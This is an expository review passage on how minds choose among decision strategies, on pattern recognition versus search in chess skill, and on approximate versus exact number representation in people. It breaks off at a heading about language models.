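Todd and Gigerenzer replace a list of heuristics, which would explain little more than the catalogue of subtraction bugs did, with two shorter descriptions. The first covers the parts that combine to generate the heuristics, much as repairs generate bugs in repair theory. The second covers the environment and is meant to explain why a particular combination of parts works there.

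QuickEst, a heuristic for estimating quantities, suits cases where most values are small and a few are very large, as with city populations. A person who uses it to estimate a city's population starts with a feature that most small cities lack, such as a top-league soccer team. If the city lacks it, the person stops and gives a typical figure for cities without one. Only the few larger cities require more questions. A researcher can work out from population statistics that this order will save effort, without watching anyone make an estimate.

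That independence matters because the explanation would be circular if researchers inferred the environment's structure from the heuristics people seem to use. Even a good fit shows only that a heuristic would serve people well, and they might be using something else that works about equally well. Todd and Gigerenzer acknowledge that they do not yet have a well-developed language for describing environments, so in many cases nobody can predict which heuristic should work.

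## How a strategy gets chosen and the regress objection

The *strategy selection problem* is the question of how a mind with many strategies settles on one for a given problem, such as whether to compare two cities by take-the-best or by a weighted sum. Without an answer, a toolbox theory can explain almost any choice afterwards but predict very few in advance. Sweers (2015), in *Adapting the Adaptive Toolbox*, notes that Gigerenzer and his colleagues have suggested several answers without committing to any, and that some critics therefore think nobody can test the theory properly.

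### The regress argument

A more radical objection is that no answer is possible:

1. For many problems, a mind has several strategies that it could use.
2. It has to select one of them before it can use it.
3. Selecting a strategy is itself a problem for which the mind has several strategies.
4. The mind therefore has to select a strategy for selecting, then a strategy for selecting that one, and so on without end. It never starts on the original problem.

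People do solve problems, so at least one of the three premises must be false. A critic of toolbox theories will say premise 1 is false.

The regress objection is strongest against theories in which people deliberate about how to decide. Beach and Mitchell proposed in 1978 that people weigh each strategy's benefits against its costs and pick the one with the greatest net benefit. *The importance of learning when making inferences* (Rieskamp, 2008) objects that it is unclear which strategy people use for this weighing and how they select it. *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2017) also points out that a complete analysis of costs and benefits would usually take much longer than using the most accurate strategy.

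Some toolbox theorists have suggested that a higher-order heuristic picks the others. This stops the regress only if there is just one such heuristic or nothing has to select it.

A race between strategies, like the one between calculation and memory in Logan's instance theory, avoids premise 2, because the mind doesn't have to select either. But this works only for strategies that can run at the same time, and a child can't count from one and count up from six on the same fingers.

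### Learning which strategy pays

Most psychologists who reply to the regress deny premise 3. Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, proposed that people learn by reinforcement which strategy to select. In their strategy selection learning theory (SSL), each strategy i has an expectancy q(i), and the person selects it with probability

p(i) = q(i)/(q(1) + q(2) + …)

If the strategy then earns a payoff r, its expectancy becomes

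new q(i) = q(i) + r

The expectancies of the other strategies stay the same. Siegler's simulations of children's addition select strategies in a similar way. The model has no step that compares costs and benefits, and it has only one selection rule, so it doesn't need another rule to select that one.

Rieskamp applied the theory to an experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks, in which 24 people repeatedly judged which of two shares would do better. They earned 7 pence for each correct answer and paid 1 penny for each cue they looked up. He estimated that the starting expectancies added up to 18 times the payoff for a correct answer, with 41% for take-the-best and 59% for the weighted sum. Take-the-best therefore starts at 7 × 18 × 0.41 = 51.66 and the weighted sum at 74.34. Leaving aside the cost of cues, one win with take-the-best raises its expectancy to 58.66. If the person goes on to win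 only with take-the-best, the probabilities change as follows:

| Wins with take-the-best | Expectancy of take-the-best | Probability of selecting it next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.66 | 41% |
| 1 | 58.66 | 44% |
| 4 | 79.66 | 52% |
| 10 | 121.66 | 62% |

Participants who weighed the costs beforehand should have bought few cues from the start, because guessing earned 3.5 pence on average, while buying all six cues left at most 1 penny. Yet Rieskamp estimated that 14 of the 24 participants initially preferred the weighted sum. This supports the view that people learn which strategy to use rather than choosing it by deliberation, although the estimates assume that his model is right. The model predicted participants' choices with an average probability of 0.71, compared with 0.50 for chance.

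The theory also predicts that habits are hard to break. After 100 wins with take-the-best, the person in the example would need 97 wins with the weighted sum to become equally likely to use either strategy, even if take-the-best earned nothing more. Bröder and Schiffer found a similar inertia when they changed the payoffs midway through an experiment. Bröder and Newell (2008) report in *Challenging some common beliefs* that most participants kept using their old strategy, and that a hint about the change helped only slightly.

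### When few strategies are usable

People sometimes have few strategies to choose from. According to the theory of *cognitive niches*, which Marewski and Schooler proposed in 2011, people choose only among the strategies they can apply in the situation. They cannot apply a strategy if they do not have, or cannot recall, the information it needs.

For example, a student who recognises neither of two German cities can only guess which is larger, and a student who recognises only one can't compare what she knows about both.

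Cognitive niches make premise 1 false for only some problems. When the student knows several facts about both cities, she can still use either take-the-best or a weighted sum. Niches therefore make selection easier, but some other process has to complete it.

### Estimating what each strategy is worth

SSL learns how well a strategy works on average, so it can't learn to use one strategy on some problems and another on the rest. RELACS, a learning model by Erev and Barron, has the same limitation. Lieder and Griffiths propose instead that people learn to predict how well each strategy will do on a particular problem. Their theory, *rational metareasoning*, takes its name from research in artificial intelligence on how a program should decide what to compute. The value of using strategy s on a problem is

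VOC(s, problem) = E[U | problem, s] − γ E[T | problem, s]

VOC stands for "value of computation". E[U | problem, s] is the expected benefit of the resulting decision, E[T | problem, s] is the expected time the strategy takes, and γ is the benefit lost per unit of time. People estimate the benefit and the time from features of the problem, using weights learned from experience. The model draws these weights at random from their plausible range and picks the strategy with the highest estimated value, so that it sometimes tries a strategy whose value is still uncertain.

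Lieder and Griffiths tested the theory with two methods of sorting numbers. In *cocktail sort*, a person goes back and forth through the list, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. In *merge sort*, they combine short sorted lists into longer ones. Suppose someone has learned that cocktail sort takes about 20 seconds plus 8 seconds for each number that is larger than the next one, and that merge sort takes 5 seconds per number. For a list of 60 numbers in which only one is larger than the next, she expects cocktail sort to take 28 seconds and merge sort 300. If 58 numbers are larger than the next, she expects cocktail sort to take 484 seconds and merge sort still 300. Both methods always sort the list correctly, so she picks the faster one each time, even if she has never sorted such a long list.

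In the experiment, 100 people practised merge sort and cocktail sort on 11 lists, then chose a method for each of several new lists. They chose merge sort for 82% of the long lists in nearly reverse order, where it was faster, but for only 30% of the long lists that were nearly sorted. 83% of people chose merge sort more often when it was the better method than when it was not, and rational metareasoning produced this pattern in 70.5% of simulations. SSL and RELACS failed to adapt because cocktail sort had been faster on most of the practice lists. SCADS, the model of children's addition, produced the pattern in 59% of simulations, but only in a version with categories designed for this experiment.

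The result is strong evidence against the view that people learn only from a strategy's average success, but weaker evidence for the mechanism that Lieder and Griffiths propose. People did better than the model, perhaps because they understood how the two methods work and could reason that swapping neighbours would be slow on a reversed list.

People also learned how much thought to give a problem. In one experiment, choosing carefully between gambles took more time than it was worth, and the proportion of gambles that people examined at all fell from 37% to 19%. In another, the gambles with small stakes became the only way to win points, and people then looked up 6.4 payoffs per gamble instead of 5.0.

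SSL did better than rational metareasoning on the data for which Rieskamp and Otto had designed SSL, with less than half the average squared error. One strategy worked best throughout their experiment. Lieder and Griffiths caution that the comparison depends on assuming that people had only two strategies. People might also use averages when all the problems are alike and features when they differ.

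Lieder and Griffiths say that the mind "side-steps" the regress by learning the value of a strategy instead of computing it. As in SSL, a single fixed process selects the strategy, so premise 3 is false. They suggest that the brain could estimate these values within a fraction of a second, as a simple neural network would. However, they supplied both the strategies and the relevant features of each problem. A full theory would have to explain how people learn which features matter.

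### Inferring a person's toolbox from choices

Mohnert, Pachur and Lieder (2019), in *What’s in the Adaptive Toolbox and How Do People Choose From It?*, tried to find out which strategies each person has. They used data from 64 people who had each made 276 choices between two gambles. They started with the strategy that best predicted a person's choices, then added whichever of ten others improved the predictions most, and so on. They kept the set of strategies that did best on choices they had not used to estimate the cost of time, and tested it on further choices:

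| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Everyone maximises expected payoff | 65.8% |
| Each person always uses their own best-fitting strategy | 69.4% |
| Personal toolbox, with strategies selected at random | 65.7% |
| Personal toolbox, with learned estimates of value | 68.6% |
| Personal toolbox, with a full analysis of costs and benefits | 73.3% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 76.9% |

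The average toolbox had 4.3 strategies. About 80% of toolboxes included maximising expected payoff, and 71% included minimax, which means choosing the gamble whose worst outcome is least bad.

The toolbox with a full cost-benefit analysis predicted choices better than any single strategy, which suggests that people match strategies to problems. But that model uses the expected payoff of the choice each strategy would make. To calculate this exactly, a person would have to run every strategy first, and would then have no reason to select one. Mohnert and colleagues accept that a full analysis may be too demanding for a human mind. The version with learned estimates is more realistic, but it predicted slightly fewer choices than a model in which each person always uses one strategy. This may be because they trained it on randomly generated gambles instead of everyday choices.

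Cumulative prospect theory did best. It uses one formula, rather than a toolbox of strategies, and distorts payoffs and probabilities in the same way on every problem. Its success doesn't show that people compute this formula. In other experiments, which tracked what people looked at, participants often compared gambles one feature at a time, as many heuristics require. The formula might summarise the combined results of several heuristics, much as the min model summarised a mixture of children's strategies.

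### One process instead of many

A mind with only one way of deciding would not face the regress, because premise 1 would be false. In *evidence accumulation* models, a person collects evidence until the balance in favour of one option reaches a threshold, and then chooses that option. Ben Newell argued in 2005 that this process is more like an adjustable spanner than a box of tools.

The comparison of Essen and Bremen from the previous section shows how one process can behave like two strategies. Suppose each cue adds its validity to the balance for the city it favours. Having been an exposition site puts Essen ahead by 0.91. With a threshold of 0.5, the person stops there and chooses Essen, as with take-the-best. With a threshold of 2, the person continues. The soccer team reduces Essen's lead to 0.04, and the state capital puts Bremen ahead by 0.73. If there are no more cues, the person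 chooses Bremen, as with a weighted sum.

Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch's *parallel constraint satisfaction* model has no such threshold. It is a small network with a unit for each cue and each option. Cues and the options they favour activate each other, while the options inhibit each other. Activation passes back and forth until the network is stable, and the person chooses the more active option. All the cues contribute to every choice, so the model is closer to a heuristic ensemble than to a strategy mixture.

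It has been hard to tell from experiments whether people use a toolbox of strategies or a single process. Across 11 experimental conditions that Bröder summarised, more people used take-the-best where it paid better, with a correlation of 0.83. A toolbox theorist would say that these people selected a better strategy, while Newell could say that they lowered their threshold. Bröder and Newell concluded in 2008 that the data could not be used to decide between the two explanations.

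The way people search for cues gives some support to the idea that they use a threshold. In the experiment with shares, a third of the participants always stopped at the first cue that separated the two shares. The others stopped there on 70% of trials. A threshold would easily explain this intermediate behaviour if people stop after a strong cue but continue after a weak one. A toolbox theorist has to assume that they switch between strategies. In 2007, Newell, Collins and Lee found that a model with an adjustable threshold described people better than separate strategies did, even after a penalty for its greater flexibility.

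Lieder and Griffiths ran an experiment in which people used attributes with stated validities to judge which of two companies deserved a loan. Take-the-best was the right strategy on half of the trials and a weighted sum was right on the other half, so a person who always used one of them would do no better than chance. People chose correctly 76% of the time, which suggests that they switched between strategies.

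Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that a single strategy might have worked on both kinds of trial, and it is possible to construct one. Instead of adding up the validities v, a person could add up ln(v/(1 − v)), which is how probability theory weights independent cues. A validity of 90% then counts for 2.20 and one of 60% for only 0.41:

| Favours company A | Favours company B | Take-the-best | Sum of validities | Sum of ln(v/(1 − v)) | Right choice |
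|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60%, 57% | A | B | A | A |
| 90% | 87%, 85% | A | B | B | B |

This rule makes the right choice on every trial where take-the-best was right. It makes the wrong choice on some other trials, such as when an attribute with 63% validity opposes two with 53% and 51%, but people also made mistakes. The experiment therefore rules out the explanation that people learned a single favourite from these two strategies, but it doesn't show that people select among strategies at all.

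Decision times could help distinguish take-the-best from parallel constraint satisfaction. Someone using take-the-best should take equally long on two problems that the same cue decides, whatever the remaining cues favour. A parallel constraint satisfaction network should take longer to reach a stable state when cues conflict.

Even if a single-process theory is correct, it may not remove the selection problem. Brighton and Gigerenzer reply that a mind with one strategy still has to select suitable parameters for every new class of problem. Something has to set the threshold at 0.5 for one task and 2 for another, or set the connection strengths in a network. If that requires a choice between several methods, the regress starts again. Supporters of a single process can answer that people gradually learn the threshold, but toolbox theorists can say the same about strategies.

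### Where a good toolbox comes from

Even a mind that selects strategies well needs a good set of them, or toolbox, to select from. Gigerenzer and his colleagues say that evolution and learning adapt the toolbox to its environment. But finding a good toolbox may be *intractable*, meaning that the time required grows so fast with the size of the problem that solving any but the smallest cases is impractical.

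Even take-the-best raises this difficulty. Nine cues have 362,880 possible orders, and 20 cues have about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. Sweers reports that Schmitt and Martignon showed in 2006 that finding the best order, or one sufficiently close to it, is intractable in general. People can still rank cues by validity without trying every order, but the resulting order may not be the best.

Sweers extended the analysis to a whole toolbox, including the part that selects a heuristic. She found that using a toolbox is tractable, but adapting one is tractable only if the environment meets certain restrictions. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* makes the stronger claim that adaptation needs astronomical resources to guarantee even minimal rationality.

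Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) argue in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* that the problem with toolboxes also affects theories in which people make the best use of limited resources, such as rational metareasoning. In their view, these theories make thinking easy by leaving the hard part to evolution. Evolution could tractably produce a mind that tries to maximise expected utility, but that mind would then face intractable decisions.

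These results concern what adaptation can guarantee across a wide range of possible environments. The environments in which people evolved and learned may be much easier to adapt to, and evolution offers no guarantees anyway. The results do show that to explain a toolbox by calling it "adapted", a theorist also has to say which features of the environment made adaptation feasible.

### Does the regress defeat toolbox theories?

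SSL shows that the regress is avoidable. A computer running SSL with two strategies and one selection rule selects a strategy on every trial without first selecting a way to select. Even if people don't work this way, premise 3 is not true of every possible mind with a toolbox. A toolbox theory therefore needs a selection mechanism, but the objection doesn't show that such a mechanism is impossible.

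To meet this demand, toolbox theories must accept that, at some level, the mind runs a process without choosing it from a set of alternatives. Gigerenzer prefers several simple selection mechanisms to one universal algorithm, but then something has to determine which of them operates. The situation might determine this if only one mechanism ever applies at a time, but if two could apply, his theory needs a further rule.

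## Stored patterns and search in chess skill

A chess player often has 30 or more legal moves and cannot think them all through, so the player has to pick out the few worth considering. One explanation of chess skill is that masters recognise patterns of pieces they have seen before, which bring good moves to mind. Another is that masters are better at *search*, working out the positions that could follow from each move. Most psychologists accept that players do both but disagree about how much each contributes.

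### Remembering a position after five seconds

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot wanted to know why chess masters find good moves that weaker players overlook (*Thought and Choice in Chess*, 1978). Between 1938 and 1943, he asked players to think aloud while choosing a move in an unfamiliar position from a real game. He found no large differences in how many moves the players considered or how far ahead they looked (Chase and Simon, *Perception in Chess*, 1973). Even the grandmasters seldom examined more than 100 continuations (Gobet, *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, 1998). But masters thought mainly about good moves, while weaker players spent a lot of time on bad ones.

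De Groot did find a large difference in memory. He showed players a position briefly and asked them to rebuild it. *A Chess-Position Memory Test (from Adriaan de Groot)* (2009) describes a version in which the grandmaster Max Euwe, de Groot himself, an expert and an average player waited about half a minute before rebuilding a position with 22 pieces. Grandmasters and masters typically placed 23 or 24 of 25 pieces correctly after seeing a position for five seconds or less.

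Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a good amateur (a "class A" player) and a beginner, who each saw the positions for five seconds. On the first attempt, they placed this many pieces correctly on average:

| Position | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five middle games, 24–26 pieces | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Five endgames, 12–15 pieces | 8 | 7 | 4 |

The master may have scored lower than de Groot's masters because some of the positions were taken from the middle of an exchange of pieces. On nine quieter positions, he placed 81% of the pieces correctly, the class A player 49% and the beginner 33%.

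Chase and Simon also put the pieces on random squares. All three players then did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, so the master's advantage did not come from a better general memory. However, each player saw only four random boards. Later experiments found that strong players remember random positions slightly better than weak players do. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, reply that the theory predicts this small difference, because some familiar patterns turn up by chance and a master knows more of them.

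### Finding the edges of a chunk

A *chunk* is a familiar group of pieces that a player stores in long-term memory and can treat as one unit. If a person can hold only five units in short-term memory, someone who sees only separate pieces can remember five pieces, while a master whose chunks contain four or five pieces each can remember more than 20.

Chase and Simon used the pauses between placing pieces to find out which pieces belonged to the same chunk. They first had players copy a position that stayed in view, and assumed that a player took in one chunk per glance. Players rarely paused for more than two seconds between pieces from the same glance, so Chase and Simon treated a longer pause in the memory test as the start of a new chunk.

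They checked this rule by recording whether each piece attacked or defended the one placed before it, stood next to it, or had the same colour or type. If short pauses occur within chunks, pieces placed in quick succession should be more closely related. The memory test gave these results:

| Relation between successive pieces | After a short pause | After a long pause | All possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
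| None of the five | 3% | 26% | 32% |
| Mostly pawns side by side | 22% | 1% | 1% |
| Mostly neighbouring pawns, one defending the other | 18% | 3% | 2% |
| Neighbours of different types, one defending the other | 20% | 19% | 5% |

In most cases, the piece placed after a long pause was related to the previous one about as often as chance would predict. The bottom row is an exception. Chase and Simon suggest that players used the part of the board they had already rebuilt to recall what stood next to it.

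In middle games, the master's first chunk contained 3.8 pieces on average, compared with 2.6 for the class A player and 2.4 for the beginner. He also recalled more chunks (7.7, compared with 5.7 and 5.3), which Chase and Simon had not expected. He may have filled some gaps by working out where pieces ought to be. De Groot had pointed out that people can get more than 44% of a position right by setting up a typical one.

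Hand size also limited the chunks measured in this experiment, because players picked up several pieces at once. When Gobet and Simon repeated the experiment on a computer, they found average chunk sizes of up to 17 pieces in masters and grandmasters. Pauses therefore seem to be a good guide to which pieces belong together, but the original experiment underestimated the size of masters' chunks.

### Estimating the size of the library

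Nobody has listed the patterns that a master knows. Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin instead wrote a program, MAPP, that learns patterns and uses them to recall positions. It stores them in a *discrimination network*, a branching series of tests. An invented example shows how such a network grows:

1. The program sees a white king on g1 and a white rook on f1. It adds the test "Is there a white king on g1?" and stores the pair of pieces at the end of that branch.
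2. It later sees the same pair with a pawn on g2. The stored pattern fits but is incomplete, so the program adds the pawn.
3. It then sees a king on g1 with no rook on f1. The stored pattern doesn't fit, so the program adds a test for the rook, which splits the branch in two.

Simon and Gilmartin's program had about a thousand patterns and recalled chess positions roughly as well as a good amateur. According to Gobet's *Chunks*, they extrapolated that a master would need about 50,000 patterns, with a range of 10,000 to 100,000.

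A small difference in the rate of improvement can produce a range that wide. Suppose a program with 1,000 patterns places 10 pieces correctly and a master places 20. If each doubling of the number of patterns adds three pieces, the program needs about 10,000 patterns to match the master. If each doubling adds one and a half pieces, it needs about 100,000.

Later simulations with CHREST, a successor to MAPP, used up to 300,000 chunks to model masters. The theory allows for libraries of this size, since learning 300,000 chunks at about eight seconds each would take about 670 hours. But these figures are estimates of what a particular program needs, and a person who uses each pattern more flexibly might need fewer.

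The psychologist Dennis Holding argued that 50,000 chunks was too many, because one chunk could cover the same group of pieces anywhere on the board if it recorded only how the pieces stand in relation to each other. But players recall mirror images of positions less well than the originals, even though mirroring preserves those relations. Gobet and Simon conclude that chunks include the pieces' locations, so the same group on different squares needs separate chunks.

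Chase and Simon examined a sample of the master's stored patterns. Of the 77 chunks he used in 14 positions, 60 were pawn chains, castled-king positions or clusters of pieces of one colour. A researcher can understand a good deal about a player's stored patterns from a sample like this one, the learning mechanism and the games the player has studied. The mechanism generates patterns, as similar mechanisms generate children's strategies, but the patterns depend on the games studied, so two masters would presumably have stored different ones.

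### Templates

Holding also found two weaknesses in the chunking theory. Players who do another task between seeing a position and rebuilding it still recall it almost as well. If they held the chunks only in short-term memory, the other task should have displaced them. Chunks of six or seven pieces also seem too small to explain how a master grasps the character of a whole position.

In 1996, Gobet and Simon therefore proposed that chunks that recur often grow into *templates*, larger patterns with a fixed core and open *slots* for details that vary. For example, a template for a familiar opening might fix the pawns and the castled king but leave a slot for a knight that could be on one of several squares. Filling a slot is much faster than learning a new chunk, so a master who recognises the template can store the details in long-term memory within a few seconds.

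### The case for search

Holding's main objection was that de Groot had underestimated search. De Groot had tested few players, so he could have missed a real difference. Gobet gave one of de Groot's positions to 48 Swiss players, 12 at each of four levels, and had them think aloud for up to 30 minutes. He grouped them by *Elo rating*, a score based on a player's results against other rated players:

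| | Masters (2200–2450) | Experts (2000–2200) | Class A (1800–2000) | Class B (1600–1800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average depth of search, in single moves by either side | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Positions examined | 58 | 58 | 57 | 34 |
| Different first moves considered | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Minutes before starting to search | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 |

Masters searched reliably deeper than class B players, as Holding would expect. But they considered fewer first moves than class A players, which suggests that they recognised the promising ones. The number of positions examined did not differ reliably between the levels. Average depth explained about 19% of the variance in the quality of the chosen move.

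The strongest players don't always search the most. In a study by Saariluoma, masters examined 52 positions on average, while an international master and a grandmaster examined only 23 and did not look as far ahead. The two stronger players might have needed less search because they saw the answer sooner. When Campitelli and Gobet used more complex positions, stronger players searched much deeper and faster, and examined more positions, so a difference in search ability may not show up in easy positions.

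In *Expertise in complex decision making*, Connors, Burns and Campitelli repeated de Groot's study with 22 players. Grandmasters and international masters searched faster than weaker players, but the results supported de Groot's overall conclusions.

Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012), in *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, tested what deliberation adds by comparing the move players first preferred with the one they finally chose, using a computer program to score both. Both experts and weaker players chose better moves after thinking longer, on easy and difficult problems. This is good evidence that experts don't simply play the first move they recognise. However, stronger players' first moves were already better, and all the problems were tactical, with a clear best move, so calculation was especially useful.

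### What fast chess can show

In *blitz* chess, each player has five minutes for the whole game, or 7.5 seconds per move in a 40-move game. Burns (2004) reasoned in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* that blitz players have little time to search, so their results should depend mainly on fast processes such as recognition. In three samples of blitz tournaments, results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in players' ratings, even with less than 5% of the normal time.

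This doesn't mean that recognition supplies 81% of chess skill. Suppose that a player's strength in slow chess is the sum of a contribution from patterns and one from search, and that blitz leaves only the first:

| Player | From patterns | From search | Strength in slow chess | Strength in blitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1000 | 1000 | 2000 | 1000 |
| B | 1100 | 1100 | 2200 | 1100 |
| C | 1200 | 1200 | 2400 | 1200 |

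In this example, blitz strength predicts slow strength perfectly, even though half of each player's slow strength comes from search. The correlation is high because the players who know more patterns also search better, which is plausible if practice improves both. Real players may also do some fast search in 7.5 seconds, so blitz does not isolate pattern recognition.

In the example, blitz should also reduce the gap between players. A lead of 200 Elo points gives an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, found that differences in skill predicted results less well when players had less time, both on an online chess server and in world championship matches. They concluded that slow processes matter at least as much for strong players as for weak ones. But players also blunder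 more when they hurry, which could make results less predictable even if skill were entirely recognition.

The effect of playing several opponents at once can look small or large depending on the standard. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, found that Garry Kasparov's rated skill was "only slightly lower" when he played about six grandmasters at once. The drop was 100 points, which van Harreveld and colleagues point out would have taken him from first in the world to about tenth.

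*The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players* (Petrova, 2026) describes a recent study, also correlational, in which Astudillo-Sandoval and colleagues tested 51 students with 6 to 24 months of training. The students saw 20 real and 20 random positions for five seconds each and recalled the real ones better. Their recall of real positions explained 35% of the differences in their estimated ratings, more than any test of general mental ability did. Beginners therefore seem to form chunks early. But the researchers did not measure how the students searched during a game, so the study cannot show that novices rely on patterns more than on calculation.

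### Patterns propose moves and search tests them

In Chase and Simon's theory, recognising patterns guides search at every step rather than replacing it. A familiar pattern works like a rule of the form "if this pattern is present, consider this move". The player imagines making the move, recognises patterns in the resulting position, and gets further moves to consider from them.

Stored patterns can make a chess player's search much smaller. If a player considered 30 moves at each step, looking four moves ahead would lead to 810,000 final positions. If patterns narrowed the choice to three moves each time, there would be 81. The player still has to search, because a move that usually suits a pattern may fail in the current position.

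Chess players therefore calculate from what they remember, whereas children doing arithmetic often count because they can't remember the answer.

Holding objected that most of the chunks Chase and Simon found consist of pawns, which suggest few moves. Gobet and Simon replied that pawns also indicate where other pieces belong, such as a knight in front of an isolated pawn. Holding and Reynolds also found that stronger players chose better moves in random positions even though they did not remember those positions better. Gobet and Simon answered that a memory test on the position shown misses any patterns that players recognise later, in the positions they imagine. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because researchers cannot easily see which patterns a player recognises in an imagined position.

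Merim Bilalić and colleagues partly avoided this difficulty by comparing players' performance on openings they specialised in and openings they did not play. Players remembered positions and solved problems better in their own openings, by about one standard deviation of skill, or 200 Elo points. A general ability to search should help equally with both kinds of opening, so the difference is good evidence that specific knowledge improves the choice of moves.

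### When a familiar pattern blocks a better move

Specific knowledge can also hinder problem solving. In the *Einstellung effect*, a familiar solution comes to mind first and prevents a person from finding a better one. Bilalić and colleagues asked expert players to find the shortest forced checkmate in a position that had two, a well-known one in five moves and a less familiar one in three. Many found the familiar mate and missed the shorter one, although players of the same strength could find it when a small change to the position made the familiar mate impossible. The familiar solution lowered experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker. Stronger experts were less prone to the effect.

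In a further experiment, the researchers tracked players' eyes. After finding the familiar solution, players said they were looking for a better one, but they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the first. The familiar pattern still directed their attention, so their search was less independent of it than they believed.

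## Approximate size and exact number in people and language models

Most adults can reject 36 + 59 = 295 without adding anything, because 295 is far too large, but to reject 97 they have to do at least part of the sum. Many psychologists think that people have two systems for dealing with numbers. The *approximate number system*, which is evolutionarily old, lets people judge quantities roughly, with a precision that depends on the ratio between them. The *exact symbolic number system* is the knowledge of numerals and number words that people learn from their culture and use to calculate exactly.

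If this is right, psychologists can explain many number strategies by the system each depends on. Counting and recalling facts need exact number, while rejecting 295 needs only rough size. Language models also seem to represent both a number's size and its digits, but it is less clear that they have two systems.

In the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's *triple-code model*, people represent a number as Arabic digits, as words, or as a quantity on a mental number line. Each form depends on different brain areas, and people translate between them as a task requires. In this model, people recall the answer to 6 × 7 as part of a memorized phrase, but use the number line to decide whether 36 is closer to 30 or to 60.

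### Weber's law and the mental number line

*Weber's law* describes how precisely people can compare quantities:

ΔS/S = k

Here ΔS is the smallest difference from a quantity S that a person can reliably notice, and k is the person's *Weber fraction*. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) gives a range of 0.10 to 0.25 for the human Weber fraction for numbers. A person with a fraction of 0.20 can just tell 10 dots from 12, or 100 dots from 120.

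A logarithmic number line would produce this pattern. If the mind places each number n at position ln n, the distance between 10 and 20 is ln 20 − ln 10 = ln 2, or about 0.69. The distance between 100 and 200 is also ln 2, so the two comparisons are equally easy. The same line also gives these distances:

| Pair | Difference | Ratio | Distance on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 8 | 9.00 | 2.20 |
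| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.69 |
| 8 and 9 | 1 | 1.13 | 0.12 |

People pick the larger of two numbers faster when the numbers are 1 and 9 than when they are 1 and 2 (the *distance effect*). They are also faster with 1 and 2 than with 8 and 9, although both pairs differ by 1 (the *size effect*). The *ratio effect* covers both, since people answer faster as the ratio of the larger number to the smaller one grows. Moyer and Landauer found the distance effect with written digits in 1967. Although digits are exact, the result suggested that people convert them into approximate quantities to compare them.

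But the line need not be logarithmic. The numbers could be evenly spaced if people perceive larger ones less precisely. Suppose that a person's impression of a number n varies around n with a standard deviation of wn. The probability of correctly choosing b as larger than a is then

Φ((b − a)/(w√(a² + b²)))

where Φ is the same bell-curve function as in the model of children's multiplication strategies. Multiplying both numbers by ten leaves the result unchanged. With w = 0.2, it is about 99% for 10 and 20 and for 100 and 200, and 74% for 10 and 12 and for 100 and 120. Choices between quantities therefore cannot easily show which kind of line people have.

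### Evidence that people have two systems

In *Sources of Mathematical Thinking*, Dehaene, Spelke and colleagues (1999) taught Russian–English bilinguals a set of sums in one of their languages and then tested them in both. The exact task was to pick the right answer from two close numbers, and the approximate task was to pick the number nearest to the answer. People solved the exact sums faster in the language they had practised in, and practice helped little with new sums. On the approximate task, the language made no difference and the improvement extended to new sums. People therefore seem to store exact sums partly in words, but not approximate ones.

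Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004), in *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, studied speakers of Mundurukú, a language without words for numbers beyond five. The speakers could compare and add large sets of dots approximately, but they failed at exact arithmetic with numbers above four or five. This shows that people can estimate large quantities without names for them. The result is weaker evidence that number words make exact arithmetic possible, because people with few number words may also have had little practice in calculating.

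Brain damage can impair exact arithmetic while sparing approximation. In 1991, Dehaene and Cohen described a patient who accepted 2 + 2 = 5 but rejected 2 + 2 = 9. He could no longer add exactly but still knew the approximate answer. This case alone does not establish that exact and approximate arithmetic use separate systems, because exact addition might be harder and so fail first when a single system is damaged.

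To rule that out, researchers look for a *double dissociation*, in which one patient loses ability A but keeps B and another shows the reverse. *Approximate Quantities and Exact Number Words* (Lemer, Dehaene and colleagues, 2003) reports two patients who come close to this. One had damage to the left parietal lobe, was very slow at approximation, had trouble comparing both digits and sets of dots, and was worse at subtraction than at multiplication. The other had a dementia that mainly affected the left temporal lobe and was worse at multiplication than at subtraction, but could still approximate and compare sets of dots. These opposite patterns cannot both be explained by one task being harder than the other.

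### Objections to the approximate number system

People who seem to judge the number of dots may be judging something else, such as the area the dots cover or how densely they are packed. Experimenters can't remove all such cues at once, because

total area of the dots = number of dots × average area of a dot

If the total area of a set of dots stays the same, the dots have to get smaller as their number rises, so size still varies with number. Leibovich and colleagues argued in 2017 that what looks like a sense of number may come from a more general sense of magnitude. The best evidence that people don't rely only on visual cues comes from comparisons across the senses. Barth and colleagues found in 2005 that preschool children could compare the number of dots in a set with the number of sounds in a sequence, where area and density don't directly help. People may still use area when they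 can see it.

Another objection is that people might learn numerals without linking them closely to approximate quantities. Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova (2016), in *The Source of the Symbolic Numerical Distance and Size Effects*, proposed that numerals form a network of associated concepts, like words. In their experiments, the size effect for symbols depended mainly on how often people had met each symbol, not on the ratio between the values. Small numbers are more common, so the usual size effect could come from practice. If so, Moyer and Landauer's result doesn't show that people use the approximate system to compare digits.

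### Size in the activations of language models

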